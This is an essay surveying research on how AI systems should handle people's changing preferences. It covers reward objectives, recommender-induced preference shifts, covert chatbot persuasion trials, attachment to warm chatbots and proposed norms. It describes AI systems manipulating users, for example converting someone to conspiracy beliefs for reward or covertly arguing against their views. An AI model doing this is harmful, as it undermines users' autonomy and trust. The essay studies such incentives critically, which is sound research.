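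Natural Bob gives −100 to each step in which the system shows him conspiracy theories, and believing Bob gives it +100. We assume natural Bob gives 0 to each step in which the system does nothing. The table compares showing conspiracy theories at all three steps with doing nothing throughout.

| Who judges | Showing them three times | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
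| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

Under real-time reward, the system should make Bob a believer, since two steps of approval outweigh one of disapproval. The result doesn't depend on the exact score for doing nothing, which would total only 30 even at 10 points a step.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

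Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation they use. Three of them are in the table above.

Real-time reward adds up what the person thinks of each step as it happens. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come close to it. The person who lives through a moment seems the right one to judge it, but real-time reward can favour an option that she likes less in every state. Suppose someone gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced in her original state, and 25 and 20 in her influenced state. Over three steps, leaving her alone totals 15, whereas influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25, or 45, because all her scores are higher in the influenced state. Pettigrew's weighted sum would not favour influencing her as long as the weights were fixed, because an option that every self prefers always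 has the higher sum.

Final reward uses the person's last mental state to judge everything. People often see more clearly in hindsight, and Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models resembles this objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. But a system that maximises final reward has an incentive to change the person's last mental state. In Bob's case, maximising final reward means converting him, even if there is only one step. The same incentive would lead an assistant to soothe Alice's health worries.

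Initial reward uses the person's first mental state throughout. A developer does something similar by learning a user's preferences once and then training a system on them. Initial reward protects natural Bob, but if Bob starts as a believer, the system should keep him one and convert him back if he ever comes to doubt. This is lock-in, which means holding a person to earlier preferences that they would otherwise have left behind. Retraining the system on Bob's current preferences may not free him, because believing Bob will ask for the same thing.

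Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a poet to show how. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. If an assistant motivates him to start, he will find that he hates the life and will rate every step of it at −10. His initial preferences still favor writing, so an assistant optimizing initial reward should keep him writing for as long as it can.

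Some people who value achievement above contentment would say that this isn't a failure, because Derek did say he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness. Carroll and colleagues answer that an assistant shouldn't keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has. They accept that this is a value judgement and that readers may disagree.

Another of their examples is harder to defend. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. To get him to two, the assistant has to make him anxious enough about dehydration to want three. The original Charlie would be satisfied with that amount, but the new Charlie is anxious, still falls short of his goal, and scores his situation at −5.

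The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences that the person would have had if the system had done nothing (the inaction baseline). At each step, it averages the reward over these preferences, weighted by how likely each one would have been. This protects Bob, because he would never have become a believer without the system. It doesn't protect Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry if left alone, so a system following the objective would still send him into a life he hates. The objective also doesn't reward helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached without help.

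The constrained objective maximises real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the person's preferences developing exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out any influence on preferences, even when it would be beneficial. A music teacher who followed this rule could not help a student come to love Bach. In Bob's and Derek's cases, the system would have to do nothing.

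Myopic reward counts only the next step, judged by the person's current state. A system that ignores the future can't plan to change someone for later gain, but it can still change them by accident. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a reader enjoys the first misleading clickbait headline more than ordinary news, then becomes disillusioned and rates everything lower. A myopic system offers the clickbait because it ignores the lower ratings that follow. The next section covers how far ahead a system should plan.

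Under privileged reward, the designer chooses one mental state, such as the calm, well-informed state behind reflective preferences, and treats its judgments as correct. The objective is sound if the designer chooses well, but the formula doesn't specify how to choose. Even the right choice doesn't guarantee a good result for the person who has to live with it. If the privileged state is that of ambitious Derek, the assistant still turns him into an unhappy poet.

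The last objective, ParetoUD, allows only policies that are unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that in every mental state the person could reach, they would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any of the person's possible selves without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either career.

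The veto is less helpful for Alice, because its result depends on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. If no food would arrive, ordering the burger is worse for Sunday's and Friday's Alice, so the assistant is not allowed to order it. If Alice would order the burger herself in another app, blocking the order is worse for Thursday's Alice, so the assistant is not allowed to block it. The veto is still useful because it encourages the assistant to look for something else, such as a home-style chilli that Alice would be glad to have on all three days.

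The table shows the policies Carroll and colleagues work out for three of their examples. Bob starts in his natural state, Derek is ambitious, and the clickbait column covers only one or two steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | News |
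| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Under final reward, the assistant oddly keeps Derek writing and then lets him stop just before the end, apparently because once he stops he recovers his old ambition and looks back on the poetry with approval. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three columns, by choosing what would have happened without the system. That is the better choice in these examples, but it would be a poor result for a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change how people feel.

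### Why adding the person's mental state does not settle the question

An engineer might suspect that this problem comes from a badly specified reward function. If Bob's evaluation depends on his mental state, the function could take that state as an input. A single fixed function, R(s, θ, a), could then assign showing conspiracy theories a value of −100 when Bob is in his natural state and +100 when he is a believer. Only the inputs would seem to change. This approach seems similar to the "Unchanging Utility Solution", one of the existing solutions examined in Pettigrew's book.

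The function is consistent, but a system that adds up its values over time is maximising real-time reward, which means it judges each step by the opinion Bob holds at that step. This objective is one of the eight, and maximising it converts Bob. The engineer has chosen it without comparing it with the others.

Writing the function this way also loses information. Natural Bob has a strong opinion about being a happy believer later on, and that opinion is the main reason to object to converting him. But when Bob sees conspiracy theories as a believer, R(s, θ, a) records only believing Bob's opinion of that event and omits natural Bob's.

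The engineer could restore the information by including Bob's whole history in the situation. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of these objectives that scores a complete history can then be rewritten as an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function. The reward is zero until the end, when it equals the score the objective assigns to the whole history. But the engineer has to supply that score, which means deciding which of Bob's preferences over time should count.

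Carroll and colleagues argue that more detail about a person's mental states doesn't necessarily help. They give an example that they treat as mathematically equivalent to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her there, which she rates at +10, or nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100. Once she is energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Over three steps, the real-time reward totals +100 for nudging her and +30 for leaving her alone.

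Many people who would object to converting Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana, though some would call it paternalistic. An objective that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. The cases differ in how the change comes about and whether the person can reverse it. Diana can stop exercising and will still know everything she knew before, while Bob may have lost the ability to recognise that the theories are false. A designer could try to add such facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant ones in advance for a system as general as a social media feed.

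Alice's assistant has a narrower job, and it can ask some of these questions when she gives the instruction on Sunday, including what should happen if she changes her mind. She might tell it to refuse for 24 hours, then cancel the rule if she still wants to. Her Sunday preference would then control what happens on a hungry evening but not for the rest of her life, though she may still be annoyed about the burger on Thursday.

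## Limiting the system's own influence on what people want

Alice's 24-hour rule determines which of her preferences her assistant should follow on a hungry evening, but the assistant can also affect what she prefers. If it shows her a photograph of a burger every afternoon, she may come to like burgers more and give up her diet. If it sends her good salad recipes, she may lose interest in burgers. Either change would make her easier to please, because she would no longer want one thing on Sunday and another on Thursday.

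### Influence and influence incentives

To tell whether the assistant changed what Alice wants, we need to know what she would have wanted without it. Carroll and colleagues call this the inaction baseline, and say a system influences someone if their preferences are likely to develop differently with it than without it. By this definition, a system can influence someone by keeping their preferences the same. If Alice would have become a vegetarian but the assistant's steak recipes put her off the idea, it has influenced her.

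An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. Real-time reward over three steps creates one in Bob's case, because the highest total requires turning him into a believer. If two policies tied for best and only one changed Bob, there would be no influence incentive, but training could still produce the policy that changes him.

The baseline is hard to choose in practice. For a video feed, "doing nothing" could mean an empty page, the newest videos first, or videos picked at random. Someone who follows a lot of conspiracy theorists would see many of their videos in a newest-first feed and few in a random one. The same recommender could therefore seem to draw this person away from conspiracy theories when compared with the newest-first feed and toward them when compared with the random one.

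### How far ahead a system should plan

A designer might try to remove a system's incentives to influence people's preferences by changing its planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it takes into account. Some researchers have recommended short horizons, while others have found cases where a short horizon created these incentives. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

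A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 conversations to talk someone out of a diet, a system that trains on stretches of ten conversations can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to produce a net gain. Converting Bob loses the system 100 points at the first step and earns it 100 at each later one, so a system that plans two steps ahead breaks even, while one that plans three steps ahead gains 100 points. But a system with a longer horizon can also take account of harm that appears late, which may make influence less attractive.

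Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the second effect. It applies when a person has two possible mental states, nothing happens by chance, and the move from the original state to the influenced one is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after influencing the person than it ever could without doing so, real-time reward creates an influence incentive when the horizon is long enough. Even a tiny advantage is sufficient, because the system loses reward only once, while influencing the person, and keeps the advantage for good. If the change loses the system 1,000 points and then earns it an extra half point per video, the system recovers the loss after 2,000 videos, which takes 40 days for someone who watches 50 videos a day.

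The theorem describes the best possible policies, which training may not find in practice, and real people's preferences can change back. The theorem still gives designers a reason to worry about long horizons.

Short horizons are not safe either, as the clickbait example shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader gives 5 points to an ordinary news story and 8 to her first piece of clickbait. After that she is disillusioned, and gives 2 points to news and 3 to clickbait. A system that plans one step ahead always picks clickbait, because 8 is more than 5 and 3 is more than 2. Over ten stories it earns 8 + 9 × 3, or 35 points, when ordinary news would have earned 50.

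A system that plans two steps ahead does better. It starts with news, because news followed by clickbait is worth 13 points and two clickbait stories are worth only 11. If it replans after every story, it keeps putting off the clickbait and never shows it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

The longer horizon helps here only because the reader's disappointment lowers her ratings. If she kept clicking out of habit while enjoying the stories less, a longer horizon would give a system that counted clicks no incentive to stop.

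### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Instead of relying on the horizon, a designer can predict how a system would change people and penalise it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this before a platform releases a new recommender:

1. Collect records of what users saw and what they chose.
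2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices, such as the exponential rule from the first section. Train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from their history. Nobody can observe the true preferences, so the training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the rule, predict what users actually chose.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats.
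4. Choose some "safe shifts" to compare the result with. The paper uses two. In one, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, their preferences develop as they would with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender at all.
5. Score each item that the user picks by three sets of preferences: the ones they have by then, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had with random recommendations. Train the recommender to maximise the sum of the three scores.

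A recommender that makes people love things they would otherwise have disliked scores high under the first set of preferences and low under the other two.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose tastes drifted toward whatever the recommender made convenient to like. The table shows the average totals when the researchers used the users' true preferences, which are available only in simulation.

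| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users toward one narrow set of tastes. By the end they were highly engaged, but the recommendations had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper describes this reduction as slight, though a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

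The penalised recommender's high scores show that the training worked, but not that users were better off, since the researchers trained it on the same three scores. The choice of safe shifts also matters, because weighting initial preferences heavily would bring back lock-in.

A real platform would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers did so, the penalised recommender still scored higher, but the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A platform using these estimates would have chosen the better recommender but underestimated the harm the other would cause.

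The researchers also set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so we can't use it to estimate how common manipulation is. Even with more accurate estimates, it would still be hard to decide which shifts are safe, because the preferences people would have had without the system can be a poor guide, as in Derek's case.

### Open and covert persuasion

In a randomised trial, the control group provides a baseline by showing how people's views develop without the influence being tested. Trials with chatbots have found large effects when the chatbot openly tries to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political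 opinions by flooding voters*, a six-minute chat moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

Participants in such trials have to talk about politics, which people rarely do with a chatbot in daily life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

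Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero. A small covert effect was detectable on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions. It was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

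The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the covert arguments. A brief remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

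Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though this group was not a random sample. The 21-point shift would probably shrink over time too. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

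Users of the covert chatbot also rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it. This gives companies some reason to avoid covert persuasion, but it is weak protection, since the difference was only about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

### Changed opinions and changed preferences

Someone who turns against basic income after talking to a chatbot may have changed her beliefs but not her basic wants. She may have learned that the payments would raise her taxes, while caring about her income as much as before. Support for a policy is a preference in the broad sense, but a shift in that support doesn't show whether the person's underlying wants have changed.

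*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it either warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

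After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a hundred-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was four points. But the warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by six points on average, and more likely to say they would seek AI companionship again. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and here the warm versions made people want more even though their advantage in liking had shrunk. The four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health.

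The growth in attachment should be interpreted with some caution because sadness at parting increased in all groups, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. But the random assignment shows that a chatbot's manner can affect how much people want its company.

A system with a short horizon would favour the warm chatbot because it makes a good first impression. One with a long horizon might too, if it counted how often people came back rather than how much they enjoyed the conversation. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers typically train models on short-term preferences such as first impressions, which overestimate how engaging people will find the model later.

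Using a chatbot may also affect whom people want to turn to for advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. People felt closer to all three over time, and personalisation made no clear difference. With the version that remembered conversations and the one that had no personal information, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. With the questionnaire version, their comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same.

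All three groups used a chatbot, so there was no baseline for chatbot use itself. Some of the changes might have come from thinking about relationships every day or answering the same survey twice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a more suitable comparison for isolating the effect of chatbot use, because its control group played word games for three weeks while the others talked to a companion chatbot. Four weeks later, the researchers checked whether people were still using the chatbot or playing the games. Such a follow-up can help separate a lasting preference from a habit that ends with the study.

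### How a faithful assistant can hold people back

An assistant can influence its user without trying to persuade her of anything new. Suppose the new mother who used to put her career first has an assistant that works from an old profile. It keeps sending her job openings and describing every decision in terms of her chances of promotion. This focus on what she used to want may make it slower for her to work out what she wants now.

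Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process. The user has values V, and the assistant keeps a profile M, which follows V through the running average with learning rate λ. E represents the values that would suit the user's circumstances best. At each step, the user's values change as follows:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

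The number α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user toward its profile of her, and w measures how quickly she learns from experience. The social term pulls her toward the average of her neighbours' values in a network.

Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed v, and leave out the social and random terms. The user then settles at a distance behind E of

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the model's default settings, v is 0.002 and w is 0.05, so she would be 0.04 behind without an assistant. If α and λ are both 0.1, the distance doubles to 0.08. If α is 0.5 and λ stays at 0.1, it is 0.24. Updating the profile faster reduces the distance, because a larger λ makes α/λ smaller.

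The distance between the user and her profile is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. The profile therefore looks equally up to date whether the assistant is holding her back a little or a lot. People in the model use the assistant more when its profile resembles them, so they keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

After a sudden change in circumstances, the assistant's pull delays recovery. Under the default settings, once the first adjustment is over, the user's remaining distance from E halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 31 steps if α is 0.1, and every 89 steps if α is 0.5. The paper describes the strongly influenced population in a 150-step simulation as trapped. According to the equations, though, these users would eventually reach E if circumstances stopped changing, so this kind of lock-in is a long delay rather than a permanent state.

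Delays in people's changing values could also slow society. In an extension of the model, laws and institutions follow what people value, so they change more slowly when people do. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. That fraction falls to a third when α equals λ and to a seventh when α is five times λ.

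Tomašev and colleagues prove that, with steady change and a single user, any increase in α makes the outcome worse. This follows largely from their assumptions. The pull has no benefits in their model, because the assistant carries out tasks equally well whatever α is. They also treat E as the right direction of change, though they acknowledge that this could be false, for example if society were becoming more tolerant of human rights abuses. An assistant that held people to their earlier values might then protect them.

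The proposed remedy depends on the same assumption, because the assistant would reduce its pull and update its profile faster whenever the user's values were far from E. A real assistant can't observe E, so it would need another sign that the user was struggling to adapt.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues does not provide a realistic value of α, because their chatbot argued against people's views. An assistant that repeats a user's old views could have a stronger or weaker effect. To estimate this effect, researchers could give some users an assistant with an up-to-date profile and others one with a year-old profile, then compare how the two groups' preferences change.

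### Which influence is acceptable

Comparing people with a baseline can show that a system changed what they want, but not whether it should have. Nora Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by how it came about rather than by the values that result. In one of her examples, a man suspects he is missing something in jazz and spends weeks listening to it until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The man's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course at any time.

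The influence of recommender systems falls somewhere between coercion and change that a person seeks out. Ammann describes someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a platform keeps recommending videos about it. Nobody forced him to watch, but he never set out to love jazz, and the platform may have made it harder for him to stop.

Being able to change course is only part of the test. Alice could not reverse her stomach operation, but most people would still accept her choice to have it if she understood the risks and nobody pressured her. Irreversible changes should be judged by how free and informed the person was beforehand.

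Franklin and colleagues focus on people's preferences about how their own preferences form. They argue that people have good reason to want influence that engages their capacity for reflection, serves their interests and helps them toward their own goals. Making a subscription hard to cancel does none of these things.

Education is a difficult case for any rule that requires consent. A seven-year-old doesn't choose to learn to read, and her school won't let her stop. The influence is probably justified because it leaves her better able to judge things for herself, including the school. An AI tutor that gets her interested in mathematics through good problems does the same. If it keeps her coming back with badges and daily streaks, she may want the app rather than the mathematics. A developer could check whether she still does any mathematics when the app is unavailable.

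People in therapy ask for help changing, but they can't approve every step in advance. Someone who wants to lose a fear of flying may need a therapist to challenge beliefs she still holds. A chatbot that learned her preferences at the start and kept to them might reinforce those beliefs. But her consent to becoming less afraid doesn't cover becoming attached to the chatbot, which the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests can happen. A developer should therefore measure both her fear and how much she wants to keep talking to the chatbot.

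Advertising usually serves the seller's goals, so its legitimacy depends more on whether people can recognise and ignore it. Someone who sees a poster for running shoes knows that a company wants her money, and she can walk past. If her assistant praises the same shoes without telling her that the company paid for the praise, she has no reason to be sceptical.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation had about ten times as much effect as eight weeks of covert arguments, but participants could easily tell that it was meant to persuade them. A rule that limited only the size of the effect would ban the open conversation and allow the covert arguments. Auditors can look for covert persuasion directly by sending a chatbot the same questions at different times and checking whether its answers have started to favour one side.

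## Whether a complete solution exists

Alice's 24-hour rule settles one conflict, for one person, about food. A complete solution would tell any system that acts on people's preferences what to do when those preferences change. It would have to do four things:

1. Track change, and tell it apart from noise and from passing states such as hunger.
2. Choose between a person's earlier, present and later preferences when they conflict.
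3. Judge which of the system's own effects on the person are acceptable.
4. Work with what a real system knows, which is a partial record of behaviour and some unreliable answers.

Better data and models help a system track how a person's preferences change. They help much less with deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences to follow or judging influence on those preferences, because two people who agreed on every fact about Alice could still disagree about Thursday's burger.

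### How much the eight failures prove

Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared is either harmful or too cautious in at least one example. Even an example as simple as Bob's is enough to refute the claim that an objective always gives good results. But it doesn't show how often the objective would fail with real people, and the comparison doesn't rule out that some other objective avoids both problems.

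Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist, and they don't prove that no objective can work. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a result of that kind in 1951, when he showed that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet all of a few reasonable conditions. Carroll and colleagues give no such list of conditions.

In their comparison of Bob with Diana, the tired woman with an AI trainer, an objective that uses only the numbers can't treat the two differently. If we think the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such objective gets one of them wrong, including objectives nobody has thought of yet. This argument works only for people who share both judgments, and it doesn't apply to objectives that use other information.

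In the examples, the constrained objective and ParetoUD often avoid harmful influence only by having the system do nothing. This suggests that a designer who wants a useful system must either accept some risk of bad influence or take a position on which influence is good.

The objectives fail even though the examples assume that the system knows exactly what the person wants in every mental state and how each action would change them. A real system would have the same conflicts and would also have to guess at both.

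Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. If Alice had asked a friend to keep her away from burgers, the friend would make a reasonable decision on Thursday, and Alice would probably forgive it either way. But a friend's misjudgement affects only Alice, who can argue back or see less of him, whereas an assistant can repeat the same misjudgement with millions of users. Its training may also have rewarded it for changing what they want. The comparison with friends is a good reason to aim for acceptable help rather than the best possible, but it doesn't show that current systems provide it.

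The model's reward functions also can't directly score a change from one mental state to another, which matters for the first proposed solution. They score only what the system does and what happens in the world. For example, Bob's reward function can express an objection to seeing conspiracy theories, but it can't directly express an objection to coming to believe them.

### Letting meta-preferences decide

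Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people's preferences about their own preferences should fill this gap. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually taught him to enjoy mushrooms would help him, but a penalty on every shift away from a baseline would discourage it from doing so. They want recommenders to ask users before showing something that would change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

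Meta-preferences can distinguish Diana from Bob. When Diana is tired, she may hate being nudged and still wish she enjoyed exercise, while Bob has no wish to become a believer. Meta-preferences can also settle Alice's case if on Thursday she wants a burger but wishes she didn't, because she then agrees with her Sunday self about which preference should win. If she has decided by Thursday that Sunday's rule was too strict, her meta-preferences conflict as well, and the assistant needs another way to choose.

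Ashton and Franklin recognise a more serious problem, which is that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with the user's full approval. For example, it could show Bob videos about keeping an open mind until he wanted to give conspiracy theories a chance, and then ask for his consent. Nobody knows how easy this would be. Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, which would slow such a system down, but they accept that something like a chronic illness can change them. Asking for consent also requires the recommender to predict how a particular video will affect the user, and the trials of persuasion measured only average effects.

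Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to handle conflicts between levels of preference in an early post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*. The AI starts with the preferences that a person's choices reveal and corrects them only for what that person regards as bias. Higher-level preferences overrule lower-level ones. For example, someone may want her choices not to depend on options she turns down, but still take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, even though she would leave that slice if the largest one weren't there. She would probably keep her manners and make an exception to her principle, and wanting that exception is a preference about a meta-preference.

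The post stops three levels above ordinary preferences, because a longer series might never settle on an answer. To make manipulation harder, the AI would learn from behaviour it can't affect, such as the person's choices over the past year. But it might also have to ask which habits the person endorses, and its choice of questions could influence the answers.

Armstrong later developed the idea into a programme for combining all of a person's preferences into one function. Each preference gets a weight for its strength, and meta-preferences raise or lower these weights instead of always overriding the preferences. Suppose Alice's wish for a burger has a weight of 6 and her wish to be healthy has a weight of 5. If a strong meta-preference against acting on hunger halves the first weight, health outweighs the burger by 5 to 3. If a weak one reduces it by only a tenth, the burger outweighs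 health by 5.4 to 5. This keeps a vague ideal from automatically overriding a deep attachment, but someone has to decide how much each meta-preference can change a weight. The function also describes the person at roughly one moment, so a system that used it for years would keep acting on that person's old preferences.

### What people would want if they knew more

A system could instead aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution. It works when someone has a stable underlying preference and is still finding out what satisfies it.

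The example of Alice's lunches shows where relying on informed preferences stops working. If she eats fewer salads because she wrongly believes they no longer help her, the system should give her the facts. But if she cares less about how she feels in the afternoon, she already has the facts. Her informed preference has changed along with her actual one, and the method doesn't determine whether the old preference or the new one should count.

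A defender could ask for more reflection as well as more information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could model people as reasoners with limited time and infer what they would want if they thought harder. That would catch some further mistakes, but a person who reflects carefully at 25 and again at 45 can reach different conclusions without being mistaken either time. Preferences can also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, even when people know all the relevant facts.

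Some information also changes the person who acquires it. If only parents can know what parenthood is like, a fully informed version of the career-minded woman would already be a parent, perhaps with a parent's values. Aiming to satisfy her informed preferences would then favour her later self without justifying that choice.

Nobody can observe a perfectly informed Alice, so a system's estimate of what she would want is hard to check. It is often better to tell the real Alice the relevant facts and see what she chooses. This also avoids overruling her based on a guess.

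### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the norms of its role instead of with preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do. It would still learn what each user prefers, but the norms would determine how it used that knowledge. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) also questions whether a machine aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values.

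Roles can settle cases that preferences leave open. If Alice orders a burger from a waiter, he should bring it, even if he overheard her on Sunday. If she orders it through a coach she hired to keep her on a diet, the coach should at least object. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference in what the two should do comes from the roles she asked them to fill.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant admits it is unsure what the user wants and doesn't carry preferences from one context to another without good reason. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the user's values change, and it refuses to harm other people. Developers could train an assistant to meet these standards by asking people to judge its conduct, as annotators already judge helpfulness.

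The proposal also includes a way to reduce the incentive to influence users. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for booking a restaurant and 4 for planning a diet. If it tries to maximise its total across all requests, it gains by persuading Alice to ask for restaurant bookings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing the assistant to compare courses of action only when Alice makes the same requests at the same times in each. It would then try to do each task well but would have no preference about which task she chose. They say it is still unclear how to build this into a large system.

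The main weakness is that the norms leave open some of the questions they are supposed to answer. An assistant should let Alice's values grow in acceptable ways and avoid manipulating her, but someone still has to define "acceptable" and "manipulating", and people may disagree about the definitions. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three ways of choosing values for AI: crowdsourcing, RLHF, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. It argues that none of them gives a system the legitimacy to take sides on questions where reasonable people disagree.

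Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate the norms, and that different systems can follow different ones. That makes disagreement less of a problem, though an assistant used by a whole family would still need one set of norms. Designers also can't simply copy the norms for human assistants. Chen and Xie (2026) point out in *The Alignment Target Problem* that studies have found people don't always judge humans and AI systems in the same way.

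### Regulating how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran agree that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, and propose limits on how the influence works. Their model has five parts at each time t:

- x, the state of the world.
- θ, the person's preferences, in layers that run from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values.
- b, the person's beliefs about the world.
- a, the AI's action.
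- m, the way the system presents information and asks for input, which its designers control.

The next state of the world, preferences and beliefs depends on all five:

(x, θ, b) at t+1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at t)

Separating a from m lets an auditor ask whether a change came from what the AI learned to do or from how a designer built the screen. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the full sequence of these states and actions, called the trajectory. It can only estimate well-being, so it must also satisfy five conditions. The right-hand column is an assessment of current methods.

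| Condition | What it requires | What developers can measure today |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a limit | Gaps between stated values and choices, but not the layers themselves |
| Reflective endorsement | The person has little regret when looking back from the end | Regret that people report, which the system may have shaped |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy | Average effects in randomised trials, but not the effect on one person |
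| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow | Errors on questions with known answers |
| Empowerment | The system keeps more options open when it is less sure what the person wants | Control over outcomes in simple simulations, but not in daily life |

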